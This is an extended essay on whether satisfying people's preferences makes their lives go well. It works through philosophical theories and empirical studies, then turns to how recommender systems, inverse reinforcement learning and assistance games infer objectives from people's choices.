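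Heathwood discusses an alternative view on which a satisfied desire benefits someone only if he knows it has been satisfied. A fan gains when he sees his team win, and a man who hoped for a stranger's recovery would gain if he heard the news. But on this view, a secret affair does not harm a spouse who never finds out or feels any effect. Some people will accept that, though it gives up part of the preference theory's advantage over hedonism.

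Barrett points out in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that people want things for somebody's sake. A mother might want her child to win an award for the child's sake or for her own. If the man wanted the stranger to recover only for the stranger's sake, we can leave that desire out of the man's wellbeing without excluding everything he wants for other people. This looks like the most promising reply, as long as wanting something for one's own sake doesn't just mean wanting it because it would be good for oneself. If it did mean that, we would need to know what was good for the mother before we could tell which of her desires counted.

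### Counting blades of grass

John Rawls imagines a talented man whose only aim is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Parfit adds that the man knows he could make important discoveries in applied mathematics but would still rather count grass. Parfit also imagines someone who would most prefer a life of secretly causing as much pain as he could. If wellbeing consists in preference satisfaction, these could be the best lives for the people who want them.

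Better information might not change their minds, because the grass-counter already knows about the mathematics and the sadist already knows what he is doing.

Defenders can instead accept that the grass-counter and the sadist have lives that are good for them. They can say that the grass-counter wastes his talent and the sadist is wicked, but that wasting talent or being wicked is not the same as being badly off. This reply is fairly convincing for the grass-counter, especially if mathematics would bore him. It is harder to accept for the sadist, although the theory implies only that his life is good for him, not that anyone should help him lead it.

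Some defenders might reply that no real, well-informed people are like this. Parfit thought this reply inadequate, and he seems right, because a claim about what wellbeing consists in must also hold in imagined cases. Actual cases may be enough only for the evidential claim.

### Informed preferences and ideal advisers

Moving to informed preferences creates new problems. James Griffin, a philosopher who held a version of the informed theory, did not like caviar but supposed that he might want it if he fully appreciated it. Giving him caviar straight away would still not benefit him, because he could not yet appreciate it.

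Railton's solution was to treat your fully informed self as an ideal adviser. On this view, what is good for you is what the adviser would want for you as you actually are, rather than what the adviser would want for itself. Griffin's adviser might love caviar but still recommend that you eat bread, or that you gradually learn to appreciate caviar.

The adviser would also have to wish you well, since he might instead find your ignorance pathetic and wish you ill. We could stipulate that he wants only what is good for you, but then we would be defining your good as whatever someone who wanted your good would want for you, which is circular.

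Other critics doubt that a fully informed adviser makes sense, among them David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb, who object on different grounds in papers from the mid-1990s that Fumagalli quotes. Sobel thought Railton's change avoided confusing your interests with those of your informed self, but he called the hope of constructing a fully informed viewpoint "misguided". To compare life as a nun with life as a touring musician, for example, an adviser would need to know what each was like from the inside. But part of what life in a convent is like may be never having known anything else, and nobody could combine that with memories of touring.

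Rosati argued that an actual person might not recognise her informed self's judgements as authoritative. Loeb thought this self would be so different from her that it was hard to see why its wishes, even its wishes for her, should matter to her good. These objections are serious for the ideal version, but they matter much less if we only tell the thirsty man that the river is polluted, since he will be much the same man after hearing it.

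Critics also charge that requiring preferences to be "informed" covertly assumes a theory of the good. If the adviser knows only ordinary facts, he may approve of counting grass. If he also knows which things are worth having, then their worth, not his preference, explains why they are good for you. Sidgwick, as Parfit reads him, began with a definition based on what a person would desire if she foresaw all the consequences, but rejected it in favour of what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. The second definition requires a view about what there is reason to want. The charge is fair against anyone who expects information to remove every embarrassing preference, but it does not refute someone who corrects mistakes of fact and accepts whatever preferences are left.

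### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli begins his defence of the informed-preference account of wellbeing with Sugden's complaint about an "inner rational agent". Critics add that it does not help to treat informed preferences as merely what people would prefer in other circumstances, because we may learn little from such preferences about the wellbeing of actual people.

He replies that we can check whether preferences are consistent and well informed without assuming anything about the mental process behind them. He illustrates this with a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They call one option unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with the setting, they leave the question open unless they can show that she misunderstood her options and would otherwise have chosen differently.

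Suppose a diner takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, but never takes a stale sandwich when either is available. The method ranks both cake and fruit above the sandwich without assuming that she has an inner self with a hidden ranking, so Fumagalli answers the psychological charge. But the method does not rank cake against fruit, which is the choice a cafeteria planner most wants to settle.

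Another objection is that nobody can reconstruct people's informed preferences reliably. Fumagalli accepts that this is impossible if someone's choices are inconsistent enough, but he thinks they rarely are. Economists can often work from the consistent part of a person's choices, and experiments suggest that people are willing to revise intransitive choices when they notice them. Researchers can also check whether people looked at all the options by tracking their eye movements, and whether they understood them by asking factual questions. If someone will pay £4 for a mug when the shop describes it one way and £6 when it describes it another, researchers can at least report a range of £4 to £6.

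This works better for choices about mugs than for choices about pensions. Critics such as Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman note that it is hard to say how much a person should save, because a patient saver and an impatient one can both be consistent and well informed. The same difficulty arises for Ana if she knows how the videos affect her sleep and still wants to watch them at nine in the evening. Fumagalli may be right that his conditions narrow the possibilities, but when a person's present and later preferences conflict, somebody still has to decide which has authority.

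Critics such as Daniel Hausman argue that preferring something doesn't make it good for you, whatever conditions the preference meets. Fumagalli replies that every theory of wellbeing has contested cases, and that satisfying well-informed, consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". For instance, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay £1 for each swap and end up with the option she started with, £3 poorer.

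But if these payoffs are just further satisfied preferences, the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. If they are things such as money or health, the argument shows that informed preferences are a good guide to wellbeing, which is the evidential claim. Fumagalli objects that the conditions for the evidential claim often don't hold and are hard to check without a theory of wellbeing. Both points make the evidential claim harder to use, but neither supports the constitutive claim.

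## How well preferences indicate what is good for people

According to the evidential claim, preferences are evidence of wellbeing, even if wellbeing does not consist in satisfying them. Similarly, a doctor can learn about an infection from a patient's temperature without believing that the infection consists in the temperature. Hausman and McPherson used the evidential claim to defend a limited role for preferences in economics. Their two conditions are that a person is concerned for her own interests and judges them reasonably well. Someone who meets both is trying to get what is better for her and will usually succeed, whatever her good consists in.

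The argument defends economists but also restricts them. Hausman (2012) concludes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy people's preferences when those preferences are not good evidence of what will benefit them. Those who think satisfying preferences can replace wellbeing as the aim of ethics would disagree.

### Checking a particular choice

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists three assumptions that Hausman makes in his later work: people have true beliefs about their options, are competent to judge what is good for them, and choose in order to promote their own wellbeing. We can ask whether these assumptions hold for a single choice. Suppose Tom buys a house with a garden 50 minutes from his office instead of a flat 10 minutes away.

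How much we can learn from Tom's choice depends on what he thought he was choosing between. If he tried the drive on a Sunday, when it took half an hour, his choice is very weak evidence about whether the house is worth a 50-minute commute to him.

Tom could probably judge how each option would affect him if he had commuted that far before and remembered what it was like. Otherwise he had to predict his feelings, and *Ecological Engineering* argues that people do this badly because they don't realise how quickly they get used to things. For example, he may stop noticing the garden after a few months.

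One check is whether he was choosing for himself. If he wanted the garden for his children, his choice may be poor evidence about what is good for him, even if it is good evidence about what is good for them. A choice can also fail this check through weakness of will. Hersch describes a smoker who carries on for this reason, although she knows that smoking is bad for her.

If Tom's choice fails one of these checks, he may still have chosen well, but we no longer have reason to infer that from his choice.

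### Who counts as a good judge

We can't tell whether someone is a good judge of their own interests without some idea of what is good for them. Hausman accepts this but thinks platitudes are enough, for example, that enjoyment makes people's lives better and illness makes them worse. People with very different theories of wellbeing can agree on these.

Hersch points out that if economists already know what is good for people, they could apply the platitudes directly and skip studying choices. He suggests on Hausman's behalf that we can use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and then trust their choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. For example, people reliably avoid shoes that hurt. This gives us some reason to trust their choice between a cotton and a polyester school uniform, even though there is no received wisdom about which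 is better.

The extrapolation is weaker for Hersch's other example, whether to require health insurance. People find out within the hour that their shoes are uncomfortable, but they may not find out for 20 years that their insurance policy is bad. Most choices that governments and companies would like help with are more like the insurance example.

### Reliable enough for what?

*Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* objects that nobody has shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of what is good for people, or that they are the best evidence we have. These are different standards. Suppose patients choosing between two treatments pick the one that is better for them 7 times in 10. If a health official who knows only the average results would pick correctly 6 times in 10, the patients' preferences are the best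 evidence available, even though they are wrong 3 times in 10. If the official would be right 8 times in 10, the patients' preferences are still evidence, but someone who cared only about the patients' wellbeing should listen to the official.

How well preferences indicate what is good for people also depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If some patients overrate a treatment and others underrate it, their errors will partly cancel out when a planner combines 10,000 choices. But if all of them underestimate the same side effect, more data will only make the planner more confident in the wrong answer.

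This objection therefore has no general answer. The reliability of human preferences varies with the kind of choice, so anyone who defends the evidential claim has to supply evidence for each kind.

### Why preferences rather than something else?

Hersch objects instead that, even if people's choices are good evidence of what is good for them, Hausman's account gives no reason to prefer them to other good evidence. Surveys of life satisfaction rely on the assumption that people can judge how their lives are going, and platitudes support this assumption about as well as they support Hausman's. Both assumptions sometimes fail. When both seem to hold but choices and surveys still conflict, Hausman's account gives no basis for deciding which to follow.

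Hersch gives the example of economic growth. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that the link was much weaker across countries and over time. Other economists dispute this. If Easterlin was right, a government that relied on people's preferences for higher incomes would put much more effort into growth than one that relied on happiness surveys. Hersch thinks that in such cases policymakers must commit to a theory of wellbeing, choose a measure for practical reasons such as convenience, or give up on promoting wellbeing.

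Hersch's objection can be partly answered. He accepts that the measures agree most of the time, and when they do, his objection makes no practical difference. Disagreement is often a sign that one of the conditions has failed, and we can look for the failure. For example, if Tom's neighbours also bought distant houses and report being miserable, we can ask whether they knew how long the drive would take.

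But people can prefer a less pleasant option without making a mistake. A composer may know that finishing her symphony will make the next two years less pleasant and still want to finish it. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, argues that economists should keep using preferences rather than happiness, partly because "happiness" is ambiguous and partly because identifying it with welfare faces serious objections. These may be good reasons, but the second is a view about what wellbeing is not, and the evidential account was supposed to let economists avoid debating what wellbeing is. Hersch seems right about the composer.

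### What a gap from happiness can mean

Researchers cannot observe wellbeing directly, so most compare people's choices with how happy people say they are or expect to be. Someone who chooses the option that makes her less happy may have made a mistake, or she may have cared about something besides happiness. She may also have been in a social trap, where other people's choices had made the situation worse for everyone and she chose the best option she had.

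Even when happiness is measured accurately, only a hedonist can conclude that people choose what is worse for them whenever they choose what makes them less happy. On an objective list theory, a composer's achievement might make up for the two unpleasant years she chose to spend on it. On an informed-preference theory, those years count against her choice only if she would have chosen differently with better information. Reports of happiness may also be inaccurate, but that is a separate problem.

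### Choosing what you expect to make you less happy

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones asked people which of two options they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The 2,699 respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, students at Cornell University and adults in a national telephone survey. In one scenario, the options were a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours' sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 and left time for six.

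In roughly five cases out of six, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, which gives some support to the claim that preferences are evidence of what is good for people. But the exceptions followed a pattern, with people more likely to choose the better-paid job than to say it would make them happier. Their expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status also helped to explain their choices, even after the researchers accounted for predicted happiness.

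Bad forecasting cannot explain this gap, because both answers rest on the same person's forecasts. Someone who says "I'd be happier in the other job, but I'd take this one" may be wrong about the jobs, but she expects her choice to make her less happy. Weakness of will could explain some cases, but in most it is more likely that people care about things besides happiness. Many objective-list theories count a sense of purpose and control over one's life as good for a person, so someone who chose them over happiness may have been pursuing her own good. If she chose for her family's sake, the choice may have been bad for her.

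These choices were hypothetical, and people may imagine they are more ambitious or dutiful than they really are. In a 2014 study, the same researchers surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their actual rankings of hospital training posts. The trade-offs in those rankings again differed substantially from the trade-offs in the students' predictions of how happy they would be, so the gap is not just a product of hypothetical choices.

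### Preferring more pain to less

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which is how good or bad each moment feels, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the whole episode seems afterwards. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), he and three colleagues tested whether people choose by memory. Thirty-two male students each held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. Half of them had the short trial first. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the long one.

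The long trial contained all the pain of the short one, plus more. Suppose the pain was 8 out of 10 for the first minute and 6 for the extra half-minute. Multiplying pain by time in seconds gives 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. Kahneman proposed that people remember something closer to the average of the pain at the worst moment and at the end, which is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one.

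Hersch reports a similar pattern in colonoscopy patients, whose later judgments of the procedure correlated at 0.67 with the average of their worst and final pain, but at only 0.03 with how long the procedure lasted. In another experiment, most people chose to repeat longer bursts of unpleasant noise over shorter ones because they also judged the experience by its worst and final moments.

The students in the cold-water experiment had nothing to gain from another 30 seconds of pain, so most of them probably made a mistake. Yet they passed two of the checks that Tom might fail, since they had tried both options and were presumably choosing for themselves. They judged badly because their memories gave too little weight to how long the pain lasted. Experience of both options is therefore not always enough to make someone a good judge of them, at least when they differ in length.

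It doesn't follow that we should measure wellbeing by adding up moments, and Hausman also rejects the view that welfare is the sum of momentary pleasures. In a later trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) had doctors leave the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes in half the cases. The extra time was uncomfortable but not very painful. Patients who had it remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to come back for another. If coming back leads a doctor to find a cancer early, the extra discomfort was well worth it. The cold-water experiment is good evidence of error only because the choice affected nothing except how much discomfort people felt.

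### Leaving it to a coin

The economist Steven Levitt studied whether people choose well when the stakes are high. He could not find out by comparing people who quit their jobs with people who don't, because the two groups differ in many other ways. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2020) describes a website he set up where people struggling with a decision tossed a virtual coin. Heads was usually an instruction to make a change, and tails to leave things as they were. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

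He collected 22,511 usable tosses. For important decisions, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go back to school, people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make a change than people who got tails. The coin was random, so the two groups should have been alike in every other respect. If the toss affected happiness only by affecting what people did, we can estimate the effect of a change as follows:

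effect of a change on happiness = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Levitt estimated that making a change when facing an important decision raised happiness six months later by 2.15 points on what seems to have been a ten-point scale. That is a very large effect, but the standard error was 0.65, so the plausible range is about 0.9 to 3.4. The estimate at two months was 0.55, which was not statistically significant. For less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, he found no effect at either date.

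If these people had judged their own interests well, those on the fence should have done about equally well either way. Levitt suggests instead that people may be too cautious about big changes. In support of this, two months later, those who had made a change because of the coin toss were more likely than those who had stayed put to say that they had decided correctly and would do the same again. Some may have been justifying what they had already done, but the people who stayed put had the same motive.

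Concern for other people could also explain part of the result. Someone may hesitate to end a relationship because it would hurt her partner, whose happiness Levitt's scores don't measure. If she leaves and is happier, she may have hesitated out of kindness, not because she misjudged what would make her happy. This explanation is less plausible for people who hesitated to leave a job, where the estimated gain was even larger, at 5.2 points. But that estimate has a standard error of 2.3, so it is only weak evidence.

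The participants were also unusual. Levitt recruited mainly through *Freakonomics*, his own popular franchise, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. He received only 8,159 responses to the six-month survey, in part because the study ended before some people were due to get it. Everyone who came to the site was having trouble deciding, so the result is evidence about weak preferences for leaving things as they are. It may not apply to someone who is sure she wants to keep her job.

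### Being paid to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow studied the everyday choice of whether to use Facebook. Their trial involved 1,661 American users who had said they would deactivate their accounts for four weeks for $102 or less. The researchers paid a random group of them to do so in the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

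The people who left gained about an hour a day. They knew less about the news but scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of subjective wellbeing, a small improvement that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Yet before the trial, the median user had wanted around $100 to stay away for a month.

Some of this gap looks like error. After the trial, the people who had been paid to leave used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group, and the price they wanted for another month away fell by up to 14 per cent. They seem to have learned that they missed it less than they had expected. But they still wanted most of the original price, even though they now knew what a month away was like. They may have been willing to give up a little happiness to get news or hear about friends' plans on Facebook. Participants also knew whether they had left,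 so those who expected a break to do them good may have reported that it did.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger trials, which again found small improvements. They involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression than people who stayed off for only the first week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04. These results strengthen the evidence that leaving helps a little, but such a small benefit would be a weak reason to override anyone's wish to stay.

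### Platforms that students would pay to lose

The Facebook trials changed one person's use while her friends carried on as before. Someone who leaves alone may miss invitations and jokes that she would not miss if everyone left. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students that tested how much this matters for TikTok and Instagram. Students were asked how much money they would need to deactivate their own accounts while others kept theirs, and what they would pay, or need to be paid, for students at their university to deactivate together. Real money depended on their answers.

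In a 2023 working paper, student users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they would have paid an average of $28 and $10 respectively for everyone to leave, themselves included. The usual measure takes other people's use as given, and by that measure both platforms made students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use a platform when others do, the result was negative for both.

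These answers are consistent. Suppose a month is worth 40 to a student if nobody has the app, 30 if everyone has it, and 10 if everyone has it but her. She would need 20 to give it up alone, but she would pay up to 10 to get rid of it for everybody. She can be perfectly self-interested and an excellent judge of her own interests, so she passes all three of the checks that we applied to Tom. Her choice to keep the app is good evidence that keeping it is better for her than giving it up alone. But an economist who concludes from it that the app's existence is good for her is mistaken, because she would be better off if nobody had it.

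This case does not refute the evidential claim, but we also need to check whether the person was choosing between the options we want to compare. A person's choice is evidence about the alternatives she had. A student who opens TikTok every day, for example, has never had the chance to choose a campus without it.

This study compares one set of students' preferences with another, whereas the Facebook trials compared people's choices with a separate measure of how they were doing. Some students may want the platforms gone because they think the platforms are bad for other people, and some may overestimate how pleasant life would be without them. To learn whether the students would be better off, researchers would have to get a whole campus to give up the platforms for a while and compare it with campuses that kept them.

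## Learning an objective from what people choose

A student who opens TikTok every day leaves a record of her choices, and the company has to decide what to infer from it. Engineers usually assign higher numbers to the options people choose, then build a system that selects options with high numbers. The idea comes from revealed-preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson began to develop in the 1930s.

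### From choices to a utility function

Suppose Ana can spend an evening on videos, a book or a walk. Samuelson's main condition is that if she picks the videos when the book is available, she never picks the book when the videos are available. Her preferences must also be transitive. If her choices from every combination of these options meet both conditions, a single ranking explains them all. We can write that ranking as a utility function, with 3 for the videos, 2 for the book and 1 for the walk.

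These numbers show only the order of Ana's preferences, so 300, 2 and 1 would show the same thing. To find out how much she prefers one option to another, an economist can offer her gambles. We can set the walk at 0 and the videos at 1. If she is indifferent between the book and a gamble with a 60% chance of the videos and a 40% chance of the walk, the book is at 0.6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility.

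Real people break these conditions. Ana opens the app on 8 evenings in 10 and reads on the other 2, so no fixed ranking explains everything she does. Machine-learning researchers usually respond by treating choice as noisy. In their most common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an option *c* is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × *u*(*c*))

Here *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *β* is 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she picks the best option almost every time. With two options, we can rearrange the formula to get the gap in utility from the choices:

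*u*(app) − *u*(book) = (1/*β*) × ln(*P*(app) / *P*(book))

If *β* is 1, Ana's choices imply a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of the app. Setting *β* to 2 would halve the gap. Her choices determine only the product of *β* and the gap, so 1.39 does not measure an amount of anything until somebody fixes the scale.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention several justifications for this formula, including that it adds as little as possible to what the observed behaviour implies. But it also requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is available. If a second, equally good video app came out, the model would predict odds of 4 to 4 to 1, with Ana reading on only 1 evening in 9. In reality, she would probably use the new app mostly in place of the old one.

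Even random errors in choice give a helper some reason not to leave everything to the chooser. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) imagine a driver who picks the best of three routes 9 times in 10 and otherwise mistakes the second-best for it. If her map shows only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly. This works because, in the model, her underlying ranking counts as correct and her errors are random departures from it.

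### Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same inference from sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system searches for behaviour that earns the highest total. The inverse method starts with the behaviour:

1. List the situations, the actions and where each action leads.
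2. Propose a reward function.
3. Calculate how likely the person's actions would be if she were pursuing that reward, perhaps noisily. A common version makes the probability of a whole sequence proportional to the exponential of its total reward.
4. Adjust the reward function until it makes her actual behaviour likely.

Suppose a commuter drives an extra ten minutes every day to avoid a toll bridge. A machine that inferred that she dislikes tolls could plan routes for her in another city, which a machine that only copied her route could not do. She might instead be afraid of bridges. Seeing whether she crosses a free bridge would help distinguish the two explanations, as long as she is good at getting what she wants.

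Assistance games make the remaining uncertainty about a person's objective part of the machine's task. In a 2016 paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues described a game in which a person and a machine are both scored by the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The machine assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions and updates them as the person acts.

Suppose such a system could lock Ana's app at nine. It estimates a 50% chance that she would gain 2 from this and a 50% chance that she would lose 3, so locking has an expected value of −0.5. If asking her first causes 0.2 of annoyance and she answers accurately, asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8. The system therefore does best by asking, whereas a system certain of its objective would have no reason to ask. But this advantage depends on a correct account of how Ana's behaviour relates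 to her preferences. If the designers assume that her only errors are random, after enough evenings the system will be almost certain that she prefers the app and will stop asking.

### Three explanations of the same evenings

Suppose something affects what Ana chooses at nine without affecting how good the evening is for her. It could be the pull of the next video, or guilt about not reading. Each row below gives the app's advantage over the book, with *β* set to 1.

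| Explanation | Gap in wellbeing | Extra push towards the app | Gap that drives choice | Evenings on the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The videos are better for her | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 8 in 10 |
| The videos tempt her | −0.61 | 2 | 1.39 | 8 in 10 |
| She feels guilty about watching | 2.39 | −1 | 1.39 | 8 in 10 |

A company that accepted the second explanation would help her avoid the app, while one that accepted the third would tell her to relax and enjoy it. Recording a thousand more evenings would not help them agree, because all three explanations predict that she would spend about 800 of those evenings on the app.

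Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner could produce the behaviour whatever the person wanted.

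Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by taking the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. These are among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour:

- She wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeeds.
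- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and fails every time.

A believable account of Ana would be longer because it would have to describe how strongly each of her biases affects her. If we reverse both her wants and her planner in that account, so that she is trying to fail at the opposite aims, the new account is almost exactly the same length.

The proof shows only that every reward function fits every behaviour, given a suitable planner. The claim that believable accounts are longer rests on informal argument, and all the comparisons of length assume a reasonable programming language. People routinely dismiss explanations such as Ana trying to fail, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. But the explanations in the table are all believable, so a designer can't use common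 sense to choose between them.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Methods for learning an objective from people's choices usually assume that errors are random. This assumption fails badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because the mistake then looks like a strong preference.

We could instead assume that a particular bias affects some choices and not others. If temptation affects only choices made on the spot, we can ask Ana at breakfast to make a binding choice for the evening. The first explanation predicts that she will still choose the app 80 times in 100. The second predicts 35, since only the gap of −0.61 is left. If she chose it 35 times, that would be good evidence of temptation, but only if she judges better at breakfast. Someone who favours the third explanation could say that her guilt is worth 3 at breakfast instead of 1, which also predicts 35.

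Bernheim and Rangel, whose method Fumagalli used to defend informed preferences, make the more modest assumption that we can discard a choice if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood her options. In one of their examples, American visitors to Britain look the wrong way and step in front of traffic. We don't conclude that they wanted to be hit. Once we discard such choices, the remaining ones may be consistent with each other.

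This is a sensible way to treat mistakes of fact, but it doesn't help much with Ana. She knows what the app is, so she doesn't seem to misunderstand anything at nine o'clock. Even if we discarded her evening choices, her breakfast choices would still conflict, so the method would leave the app and the book unranked, like the diner's cake and fruit.

### Maximising engagement

Many platforms decide what to show people by predicting engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would spend at least two minutes on a tweet. If people engage with what they want to see, ranking by predicted engagement serves their preferences.

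Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens if a well-meaning platform relies on this assumption and it is false. Their user has an impulsive system 1 and a thoughtful system 2. System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Each item also has a probability *p* of hooking system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item regardless. The authors call *p* "moreishness". Time spent on an item costs *W*, the value of doing something else. The averages are:

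session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the items that system 2 wants, and the second covers the items the user watches after system 2 wants to stop. If the utility would be negative, system 2 stays away altogether. For example, let *v* be 1.5 and *W* be 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Utility |
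|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Holds system 2's interest longer | 0.85 | 0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.625 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.80 | 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have equally long sessions, so a platform that recorded only session length could not tell that one change had helped the user and the other had hurt her. If it kept increasing moreishness to lengthen sessions, it would reach the fourth row, where she gains nothing by visiting, and one more increase would make her quit.

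If making content more moreish also makes it more valuable, the user's utility can rise at first and then fall. Kleinberg and colleagues compare platforms to a party host who refills whichever bowl empties fastest, which works well for salad but less well for crisps. They stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. Most people would accept this about crisps, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, and someone who believed the guilt explanation would reject it for Ana.

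Users in this model eventually quit, so a platform might do better to measure whether they come back. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), platforms have moved from clicks towards "long-term value" but still mostly measure it by retention or sustained engagement. Retention would reveal the disaster in the last row, but it wouldn't distinguish the second row from the third, because both users return. It also wouldn't help the students who keep TikTok only because everyone else has it.

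Recommending only what is good for people doesn't work either, because they may not choose it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes how one of its authors rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. In the paper's model, people choose the item with the highest weighted sum of "enrichment" and temptation. Suppose the weights are equal and a woman's alternative is scrolling through bad news, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 7. She will pass over a documentary that scores 6 and 1 but watch a drama that scores 4 and 5, so the drama is the better recommendation. For a student avoiding revision, it may be best to recommend nothing. To estimate enrichment and temptation, the researchers need ratings as well as choices, and they have to assume that people give enrichment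 more weight when they rate than when they choose.

### Comparing an engagement ranking with what readers want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

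Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection contained more anger (0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). It made readers feel angrier (0.27) but also a little happier (0.12). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

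This is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can diverge, at least over politics. It is weaker evidence against engagement ranking as a whole, since the overall difference was small and in the algorithm's favour. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each timeline at a single moment.

The researchers then picked, from each person's roughly twenty tweets, the ten she said she most wanted. These were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may well prefer a feed that flatters them, and the audit did not test whether such a feed would be good for them.

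### Recent field experiments

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how a video platform in China tried to get people to use it less at night. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep, and for a week in 2022 it boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. The boost increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

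Luo and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had been showing some users too little celebrity content. When those users responded to the reminders, it learned to show them more. The researchers describe this as discovering "latent" preferences and improving the match between users and content, which is the first explanation in Ana's table. The second is that the algorithm found a new way to keep tired people awake. The experiment mainly measured use and the content people saw, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the treated users received a reminder and nobody got more than one boosted showing, so the study would be worth repeating elsewhere.

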